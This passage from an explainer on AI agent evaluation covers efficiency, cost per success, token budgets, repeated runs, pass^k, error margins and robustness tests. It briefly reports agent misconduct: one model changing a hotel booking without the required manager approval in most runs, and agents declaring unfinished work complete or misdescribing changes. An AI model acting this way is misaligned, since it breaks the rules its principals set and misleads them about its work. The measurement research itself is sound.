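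Extra steps can also be useful checks, like the two file listings in Dana's read-only task. That agent took four turns instead of the minimum two, so it scores 0.5, while an agent that changed the permissions without listing the files would score 1.0.

Some evidence suggests that such checks help. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. Agents that explicitly verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and an agent close to a solution has more to verify. Still, a designer who wants agents to check their work should include the checks in the reference path.

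### Surplus steps and waiting time

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) provides reference paths for all 369 tasks in OSWorld. Two graduate students wrote the paths from the tasks' original sources, such as forum answers, and checked each other's work. They then performed the actions in the benchmark's virtual machine to confirm that the grader accepted the result.

Each task has two reference paths. One lists every action separately, and the other groups actions that a person could carry out from the same screenshot, such as clicking a text field, typing and pressing Enter. Spreadsheet tasks average 13.2 single actions, or 4.5 groups.

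Abhyankar and colleagues compared these paths with the published trajectories of 16 agents, using a measure similar to SPL. Their Weighted Efficiency Score first averages the ratio of human steps to agent steps, counting failed tasks as zero. It then multiplies the average by a penalty for steps spent on failures:

penalty = 1 − (average steps on failed tasks / step limit)

The best agent, Agent S2 running on Gemini 2.5, succeeded on 41.4% of tasks. It scored 15.6% against the single-action paths and 9.6% against the grouped ones. Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

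The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The 2.7 and 4.3 are the success rate divided by the two efficiency scores, so they include the penalty for failures. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks in the same number of steps as a human and spends an average of 30 steps on the rest, with a limit of 50. Its efficiency score is 0.40 × (1 − 30/50) = 16%. Dividing 40% by 16% gives 2.5, even though the agent wasted no steps on the tasks it solved. The penalty also depends on the limit. With a limit of 100, the same behaviour would score 28%.

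The score can rank agents differently from the success rate. Agent S2 running on Claude 3.7 solved more tasks than UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model trained for computer use (34.5% vs. 23.7%), but scored lower against the single-action paths (6.6% vs. 11.0%).

Abhyankar and colleagues also timed two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate would take a person under 30 seconds. Calls to large models for planning and for reviewing actions took at least three quarters of the time in every application, while clicking and typing took little. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because each prompt contained the history of all the previous steps.

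The agents of 2026 are much faster. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents on 50 OSWorld tasks, chosen so that scores would closely match those on a larger set. The measured time runs from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, so it excludes set-up and grading. GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting scored 90.8% and averaged 89.5 seconds per task.

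Requesting several actions at once accounts for some of this speed. Restricting GPT-6 Astra on its highest setting to one action at a time raised its average time from 127 to 183 seconds but left its score at 91.6%.

Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from a few seconds to a few milliseconds. This saved about 12 seconds of processing per task, but GPT-6 Astra took 9.5 seconds longer overall. In one case, it opened a "Save As" window but received a screenshot taken before the window appeared. It then needed another screenshot, which it requested 5.8 seconds later.

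### What a success costs

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that agent evaluations must control for cost, because a developer can often raise accuracy just by calling a model more times. They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. Their simple method ran a model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, and stopped once its program passed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents they tested, one of which cost over 50 times as much.

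The simplest way to combine cost and accuracy is the *cost per success*:

cost per success = average cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks at $0.50 per attempt, and agent B succeeds on 70% at $2.00 per attempt. Their costs per success are $0.83 and $2.86, but someone choosing between them also needs to know what B's additional successes cost. On 100 tasks, A solves 60 for $50 and B solves 70 for $200. The ten additional successes cost $150, or $15 each, so B is worth its price only if a success is worth at least $15.

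Rerunning A on the tasks it failed may be better. If a test can identify A's 40 failures, and each has a 60% chance of success on a second attempt, the retries cost $20 and solve another 24 tasks. A then solves 84 tasks for $70, which is better than B on both counts. But if A fails on the same 40 tasks every time, the retries cost $20 and solve no more tasks.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore define the measure for each problem separately. They divide the expected cost of an attempt by the probability of a correct answer, assuming that attempts are independent. If a model can't solve a problem, the cost is infinite. They also compare the result with the cost of hiring a qualified person, which sets a ceiling on what anyone should pay for a model's answer.

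The next table applies the simple formula to five agents in *OSWorld 2.0*. Costs are approximate, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | $22.30 | $269 |
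| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | $52 |

MiniMax M3 has by far the lowest cost per completed task, but it completes fewer than one in twenty. A weak, cheap agent can look good on this measure by solving only the easiest tasks. Moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 costs about $1,600 for each additional completed task. Opus 4.8 completes only two or three more of the 108 tasks, so a second run could change that figure a lot.

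### The cost-accuracy frontier

*AI Agents That Matter* introduced a graph of accuracy against cost as a way to compare and design agents. The graph shows the two measures separately rather than combining them into one number. Its *frontier* connects the agents with the best accuracy available at each cost.

The frontier includes mixtures of agents, since a user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. No other agent in the table above is both cheaper and more accurate than GPT-5.5. But sending a random 74% of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 and the rest to MiniMax M3 would also cost about $25.50 per task, with an expected completion rate of 14.7% instead of 13.0%. GPT-5.5 is therefore slightly below the frontier, although the gap is fewer than two tasks.

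Spending more money on a run often doesn't improve accuracy. In the Princeton HAL study, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks, the most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier (the set of best trade-offs between cost and accuracy) in only one benchmark. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what makes coding agents expensive. They ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the cost came from input tokens, even though providers charge less for repeated input that they have stored. Input accumulates because the model receives the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, ten turns require 55,000 input tokens and twenty require 210,000, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the input.

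On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved. They generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved, with an increase of under 0.5 million for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. An agent that can recognize a task it can't solve and stop would save its user money without raising its success rate.

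### How limits turn efficiency into success

Most benchmarks limit the steps, tokens or money an agent can use, and a strict limit makes efficiency part of the success rate. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) allows only two tool calls more than the proven minimum. The agent that earned 0.625 under SPL for using eight actions on a five-action task would fail here, because the limit would be seven.

A strict step limit can hide an agent's abilities entirely. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), when agents had to follow a shortest path exactly, those without earlier experience of the tasks never succeeded, while those with examples from earlier tasks succeeded 15% of the time. Both groups improved steadily as they were allowed more extra steps, up to six.

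The step limit can also change which agent ranks first. Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks, all within 20 steps, and another solves 70%, but only half of those within 20 steps. The first agent leads by 50% to 35% with a limit of 20 steps, but the second leads by 70% to 50% with a limit of 100. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on three-dimensional scenes, found such changes in ranking between limits of 10 and 150 steps, with overall scores rising by 12.0 to 27.7 points.

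A better report gives the success rate at many limits:

success at limit B = tasks solved using no more than B / all tasks

Evaluators can calculate this curve from a single run with a generous limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, did this for tokens. A much larger budget barely improved one model's results on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research tasks, instead reran its agents at each limit. Success rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 tool calls but hardly changed at 15, so something other than the limit caused the remaining failures.

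A curve calculated from one run assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit, which may be wrong if the agent knows its limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), telling an agent how much of its budget remained raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 36.8% to 55.4%, with the same tool budget of 50. Evaluators who impose a limit should therefore report whether they told the agent about it.

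The largest study of token budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets. They also let models submit answers repeatedly, and added data from two cybersecurity tests with even larger budgets. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budget on several benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath.

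Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed low budget may increasingly understate what they can do. Understating dangerous abilities is a serious error, because a well-funded attacker would not stop at the benchmark's limit. In one version of the experiment, however, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, which is often unavailable when agents are used for ordinary work.

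Raising a limit can add successes because it lets unfinished runs continue. Comparing runs by cost mostly identifies the ones in which the agent got stuck, so the two kinds of study can produce results that seem to conflict. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's more expensive runs on a task were hardly more successful than its cheaper ones, and that the expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. *BeyondSWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, likewise found that longer and more expensive runs did not reliably succeed more often.

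Checking how episodes ended helps show whether a token limit caused the failures. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to build an efficient program that could take over a large job. Some improved substantially without the limit, but 39 of the 60 original runs had ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent saw only part of its input file and ignored a warning that the view was incomplete. It delivered 49 answers for a job with millions of items and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

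### Does more reasoning help?

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text they generate for themselves before they act. According to the summary of the Princeton HAL study, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. The detailed results are weaker, since accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference, accuracy would be lower in about half the comparisons by chance, and ties would push the total above half. This is therefore little evidence that more reasoning reduces accuracy, but it does show that more reasoning did not reliably improve it.

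That study also used modest reasoning settings. For the Claude models, "high" meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per model call.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested newer models. Their scores, in percent, include partial credit.

| Model | Benchmark | Change in effort | Score | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | OSWorld | Low to medium | 33.6 to 57.6 | 492 to 268 |
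| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OSWorld | Low to medium | 91.6 to 91.6 | 127 to 250 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, simple scaffold | OSWorld | Low to medium | 61.8 to 75.6 | 74 to 119 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex scaffold | OSWorld | Low to medium | 75.6 to 67.6 | 145 to 189 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 | High to extra high | 75.0 to 76.9 | 914 to 1,237 |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored higher and finished faster with more reasoning. On low effort, it kept repeating actions that did not work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations, and averaged 56 steps. On medium effort, it generated more than twice as many tokens but averaged only 32.5 steps.

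Raising Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning effort to medium did not improve its OSWorld score, which was already above 90%. On the harder OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the same change raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%. High effort added only another 0.2 points and cost 72% more. Scores can also fall at higher effort, as GPT-5.6 Luna's did with the Codex scaffold, but that drop was equivalent to only four of 50 tasks. For 2026 models, extra reasoning seems to help most on tasks the agent often fails and to be mostly wasted on tasks it already handles.

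### Costs that will still mean something next year

Dollar costs depend on prices that the provider can change at any time. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. Prices also affect which models appear efficient. They found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when they measured token use, but in only one when they measured dollar cost.

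*AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes two uses of an evaluation. A company choosing an agent needs to know its current dollar cost, while a researcher comparing methods needs a measure that doesn't change with prices. Publishing input and output token counts serves both, since anyone can later recalculate the cost at current prices.

An episode with 2 million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would have cost $31.50 at Claude Opus 4.1's September 2025 prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. After an 80% price cut, the same episode would cost $6.30. The record should list cached input tokens separately because they have a lower price.

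Tokens are also an imperfect unit, because models divide text differently and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Counts of turns and tool calls avoid this problem but don't measure how much work each one involves. Waiting time matters to users, but it depends on the provider's servers. Kapoor and colleagues left it out of their leaderboard because they ran many episodes at once, and the providers' request limits could have delayed some of them. Aggarwal and colleagues report times but warn that they apply only to the service as it was on the day of the test.

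## Repeated runs and statistical precision

AgentBench's single attempt per task is not enough because agents can act differently in the same situation, even at temperature zero. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, two runs of the same model at temperature zero gave different pass/fail results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). Evaluators can measure this variation by repeating runs, but repetition does not remove the error that comes from testing a limited number of tasks.

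### Why identical runs differ

Even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different text across runs. Tiny rounding differences can change which token is most probable.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of these differences to how busy the server is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers.

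The company sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. On a test job with a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

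A small difference in wording can change whether an agent succeeds, because the agent acts on its text and then reads the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were the same, but then the reasoning continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

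Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 episodes in total. The success rates of the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero did not reduce the variation, and in one scaffold it lowered the average success rate of the coding model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero for repeatability may therefore test a weaker agent and still not get repeatable results.

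In the original τ-bench experiments, the simulated customer added further variation, because its temperature was 1.0 while the agent's was zero.

### At least once or every time

Two measures summarize repeated runs. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. Researchers first used pass@k for programs written by language models. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service.

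Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n runs. Of these choices, C(n−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes, which gives the two estimates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a task has five runs, four successes and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Only one run failed, so every pair contains at least one success and pass@2 is 1 − 0/10 = 1.0. Six of the ten pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 6/10 = 0.6. The benchmark's result for each metric is the average of these values over all tasks.

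A simpler formula, (c/n)^k, would give (4/5)² = 0.64 for pass^2. Its values are too high on average because it treats a success rate measured in a few runs as exact. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, the true pass^2 is 0.25, but the simpler formula averages 0.30 over many sets of five runs.

Raising a benchmark's overall success rate to the power k is a more serious mistake. The two agents below both succeed 80% of the time.

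| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Always solves four fifths of the tasks and never the rest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

pass@k is the right measure when a reliable check can pick out the good attempt and the failed attempts do no damage. A programmer with a good test suite could run the first agent eight times on each problem and solve nearly all of them. A hotel can't make eight attempts at changing a guest's booking and keep the best one. Every attempt counts there, so pass^k is more informative.

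But pass^k does not predict how many customers an agent will fail. If 1,000 customers each bring one of these tasks, chosen at random, each agent will fail about 200 of them. The second agent always fails on the same tasks, so the hotel can learn to send those to its staff. The first agent could fail on any task, so the staff would have to check all its work.

Pass^k depends on both skill and consistency, so *SEATauBench* also divides pass^3 by pass@1. This ratio would be 0.64 for the first agent and 1.0 for the second.

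### How far success falls in repeated runs

In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. An agent with a 61% chance on every task would have succeeded in all eight runs only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o's successes were concentrated in tasks it could solve fairly dependably.

Newer models still show large gaps between the share of tasks they solve at least once and the share they solve every time. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step work with software products and requires exact changes, with no partial credit. Kimi-K3, its top model, averaged 73.8% over three runs. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once but only 58.8% all three times, so its results varied between runs on nearly 29% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 83.0% at least once and 57.6% all three times. Princeton's reliability study also found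 a substantial gap for every model it tested.

The gap between pass@1 and pass^5 varies by agent. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two of their agents over five attempts. Devstral-2 had a pass^5 of 49.1%, about three quarters of its pass@1 of 63.5%. DeepSWE-preview had a pass^5 of 15.5%, less than half its pass@1 of 34.4%.

### ThinkingBox: 507 tasks, 20 runs each

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger repeated-run experiment. The researchers worked with Microsoft to build ThinkingBox, a system for testing agents on business tasks, and a benchmark of 507 tasks from five fictional companies: a retailer, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. They ran each model 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 episodes per model.

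Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates its grading with a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The simulated guest provides the booking reference and the exact preference only when the agent asks. To pass, the agent must add the preference to the booking and mark the support ticket as solved, without changing anything else. The grader compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the expected one. For 30 of the 507 tasks, including this one, an LLM judge also checks the agent's reply, which here must say that the room is subject to availability. Every attempt starts in a fresh copy of the environment.

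Checking the database matters because failed runs often look finished. Li and colleagues analyzed 79,853 failed episodes and found that 81% ended cleanly and included a call to a tool that changes data. But 477 tasks have no check on the agent's reply, so an agent that makes the right change can pass them even if it then describes the change wrongly to the customer.

The table shows five of the 18 models. The last three columns count tasks.

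| Model | pass@1 | Solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same success rate, but Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5% of the tasks on every run and GPT-5.4 only 25.2%. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are a real example of two agents with equal averages but different consistency. GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks on every run, more than three times as many as Kimi-K3, while Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model. A company could not reach 94% just by retrying, because it would not have ThinkingBox's stored answers to identify the successful attempt.

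These counts are a safer basis for comparison than the paper's pass^20 figures. Li and colleagues calculate pass^20 with the simpler formula, under which a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still contributes 0.36. The formula gives GPT-5.4 a score of 30.6% instead of 25.2%, but Claude Opus 5's published figure equals its exact count, so the two models' published figures are not comparable.

A single run can miss a failure that occurs often. In one hotel task, a guest wants to move from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval for the change. According to Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. At that rate, a single run would miss the violation about one time in four.

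Requiring 20 successes in a row also magnifies the effect of faults unrelated to the agent. Li and colleagues count technical errors as failures, which ended 63 of 9,157 conversations (0.7%) in a sample they audited. If that rate applied to every task, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only about 87% of tasks (0.993²⁰).

Two language models also flagged 6.3% of the simulated customer's replies for unsupported or contradictory claims, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they checked. The 20-run results therefore measure the reliability of the whole set-up, including the simulated customer, and the agent's own reliability may be somewhat higher.

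### The margin of error

A benchmark's tasks are usually meant to represent a larger set of possible tasks. A different selection would have given a different score, even with a perfectly consistent agent. For N independent tasks, each run once, the standard error of a success rate s is

SE = √(s × (1 − s) / N)

and the 95% confidence interval is approximately s ± 1.96 × SE. The table shows the margins for an agent that scores 60%.

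| Tasks | 95% margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (τ-bench airline) | ±13.6 points | 46% to 74% |
| 165 (GAIA validation set) | ±7.5 points | 53% to 67% |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | ±4.3 points | 56% to 64% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, so small sets of realistic tasks can give very imprecise results. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent passed the tests on 38% of a set of real software issues, with a margin of error of ±19 percentage points.

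The formula assumes independent tasks, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. At a 60% success rate, 812 independent tasks would give a margin of ±3.4 points. If an agent either passed or failed all the tasks from each template, the margin would be about ±6.2 points, the same as for 241 independent tasks.

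A confidence interval covers only this sampling error. It does not account for any scoring error caused by mistakes in τ-bench's answer key.

### More runs or more tasks

Repeating the same tasks reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from having selected those particular tasks. Li and colleagues separate the two in a formula. In slightly simplified notation, with N tasks and n runs of each,

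variance of the score = (B + W / n) / N

B is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, W is the average variance of a single run within a task, and n is the number of runs per task. Repeating runs reduces only W / n, while adding tasks reduces the contributions of both B and W / n.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 60%, the variance in success probability across tasks (B) is 0.09, and the average variance across runs of the same task (W) is 0.15.

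| Tasks | Runs per task | Episodes | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±13.6 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±9.0 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±8.3 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.8 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.3 points |

With 500 episodes in total, running 500 tasks once each gives less than half the margin of error of running 50 tasks ten times each. Even running 200 tasks once each gives a smaller margin of error than running the 50 tasks any number of times.

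ThinkingBox's results follow the same pattern. Running each task 20 times gave margins of ±3.7 points for Claude Opus 5 and ±3.1 for GPT-5.4, whereas a single run would have given about ±4.1 for each. Claude Opus 5's margin shrank less because its results varied less from run to run.

Repeated runs are easier to produce than new tasks, and they are the only way to estimate pass^k or to tell whether a change to an agent improved its results on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent on SWE-bench Verified to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2 points, and 36 runs for 1 point. Because the calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, an improvement detected this way is probably real for those tasks but may not carry over to others.

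### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The usual way to compare two scores is to combine their standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differ by 1.1 points on ThinkingBox, with a margin of error of about ±4.9, so Li and colleagues treat them as tied overall.

This formula suits agents tested on separate sets of tasks. When both attempt the same tasks, they tend to succeed on the easy ones and fail on the hard ones, and this shared difficulty cancels out if the evaluator compares them task by task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such *paired* comparison in general, because it adds precision without any new runs. The variance of the difference becomes

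Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

where Cov(A, B), the covariance, is larger the more the two agents' results rise and fall together.

For example, suppose two agents attempt the same 200 tasks once each. Both solve 115, both fail 61, agent A alone solves 5 and agent B alone solves 19, so A scores 60% and B scores 67%. The usual formula gives this 7-point difference a margin of ±9.4 points, so B's lead could easily be chance. The paired calculation gives a margin of ±4.7 points, which makes the difference good evidence that B is better. That evidence comes from B's 19-to-5 lead on the 24 tasks that only one agent solved, since the other 176 don't favour either agent.

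Pairing helps little if the agents succeed on unrelated tasks. It also requires per-task results, so readers cannot use it when a leaderboard publishes only total scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to several models at once.

Some differences are too small for even a paired comparison to distinguish from chance, such as Claude Opus 4.8's lead of two or three tasks over Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0. Suppose Opus 4.8 solved every task that Opus 4.7 did, plus three more. If the two models were equally good, each of those three tasks would have been as likely to be solved by Opus 4.7 alone as by Opus 4.8 alone, and the same model would have solved all three a quarter of the time.

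## Robustness when conditions change

The repeated runs described so far kept every condition the same. In ordinary use, customers phrase the same request differently, a supplier renames a field in its database, a server stops responding, or a meeting is rescheduled while the agent is booking a taxi to it. Evaluators test robustness by making such a change on purpose, called a *perturbation*, and comparing the success rate with that of unchanged runs.

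### Four kinds of change

The table applies four kinds of change to the airline customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The details are illustrative.

| Change | Example | How evaluators produce it | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | "need SF not LA on my last booking, same day pls" | A language model paraphrases the request | Every requirement in the request |
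| Altered interface | `reservation_id` becomes `reservationId` | Software between the agent and the tools translates names and formats | The data, and what each tool can do |
| Failing tool | The reservation lookup times out | Software intercepts some calls and returns an error | At least one way to complete the task |
| Changing world | The new flight sells out while the agent is working | A scheduled event changes the environment | The schedule of events for every agent in the comparison |

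When evaluators reword a request, rename a tool or make a tool fail, the correct result stays the same, so a lower success rate counts against the agent. But a change in the world or in the rules can change the correct result. For example, if a customer asks to cancel an airline ticket she bought 21 hours ago, the agent should agree under a policy that allows cancellation within 24 hours, but refuse if an evaluator shortens the limit to 12 hours. A grader that still used the old answer key would mark that refusal as a failure.

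Evaluators also have to decide what to tell the agent about changes. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ToolQA-D, in which the names, inputs and behaviour of tools change without notice. The test is fair only if the agent can discover the changes from error messages or results.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) sorts perturbations by the part of the formal decision process they alter. A timeout, for example, alters the transition function, because the call no longer has its usual effect. Hostile inputs, such as instructions hidden in a web page, need a separate test, because an attacker looks for the change most likely to do harm.

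### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues tested how agents handle rewording, altered interfaces and failing tools, but not environments that change during an episode. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA's 165 validation questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

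For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For the interface test, software changed names and formats before the agent saw them. For example, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and `flight_number` became `flightNumber`. The software translated the agent's calls back before they reached the database, so the database worked as before.

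In the fault test, each tool call had a 0.2 probability of a software-triggered fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, and server errors, request limits and network failures together made up another 60%. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty results.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then searched the transcripts for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and rated their severity.

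The next table lists the study's measures. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the table, p is the fraction of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, c is the agent's stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Quality | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks |
| | Trajectory | 1 − average difference between pairs of runs, calculated once for the mix of actions and once for their order |
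| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults, interface, rewording | Perturbed success rate / baseline success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
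| | Brier score | 1 − mean of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| | Severity | 1 − average weight of the worst violation in each violating task (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

With five runs per task, a task contributes 1 to outcome consistency if the agent solves it every time or never, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks on every run scores 1.0, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has a true score of 0.04.

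One agent can be better calibrated than another but worse at discrimination. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. Agent A always states 70% confidence, while agent B states 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed. Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its ratings which answers to check. Agent B's calibration is only 0.875, yet a user could identify every failure from its ratings. The Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is 0.79 for A and 0.97 for B.

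The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness, since it subtracts from 1 the share of tasks with violations times the average severity weight. An agent with 16 minor violations in 100 tasks gets the same score, 0.96, as an agent with four severe ones, so readers also need the compliance and severity figures.

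### What the study found

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models, especially the Claude models, stated confidence levels closer to their real success rates, but on τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings still did not help separate successes from failures. Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

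Most models scored close to 1.0 for robustness to tool faults and altered interfaces. Their scores differed much more when the tasks were reworded. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording has less effect on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different web search.

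Some of this sensitivity may come from paraphrases that change a task's difficulty. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published paraphrase names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. Other paraphrases could make a task harder, for instance by dropping the answer format that GAIA's exact-match grader expects. Rabanser and colleagues automatically removed formatting debris and very short paraphrases, but this filtering can't detect a change in meaning.

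### What the scores reward

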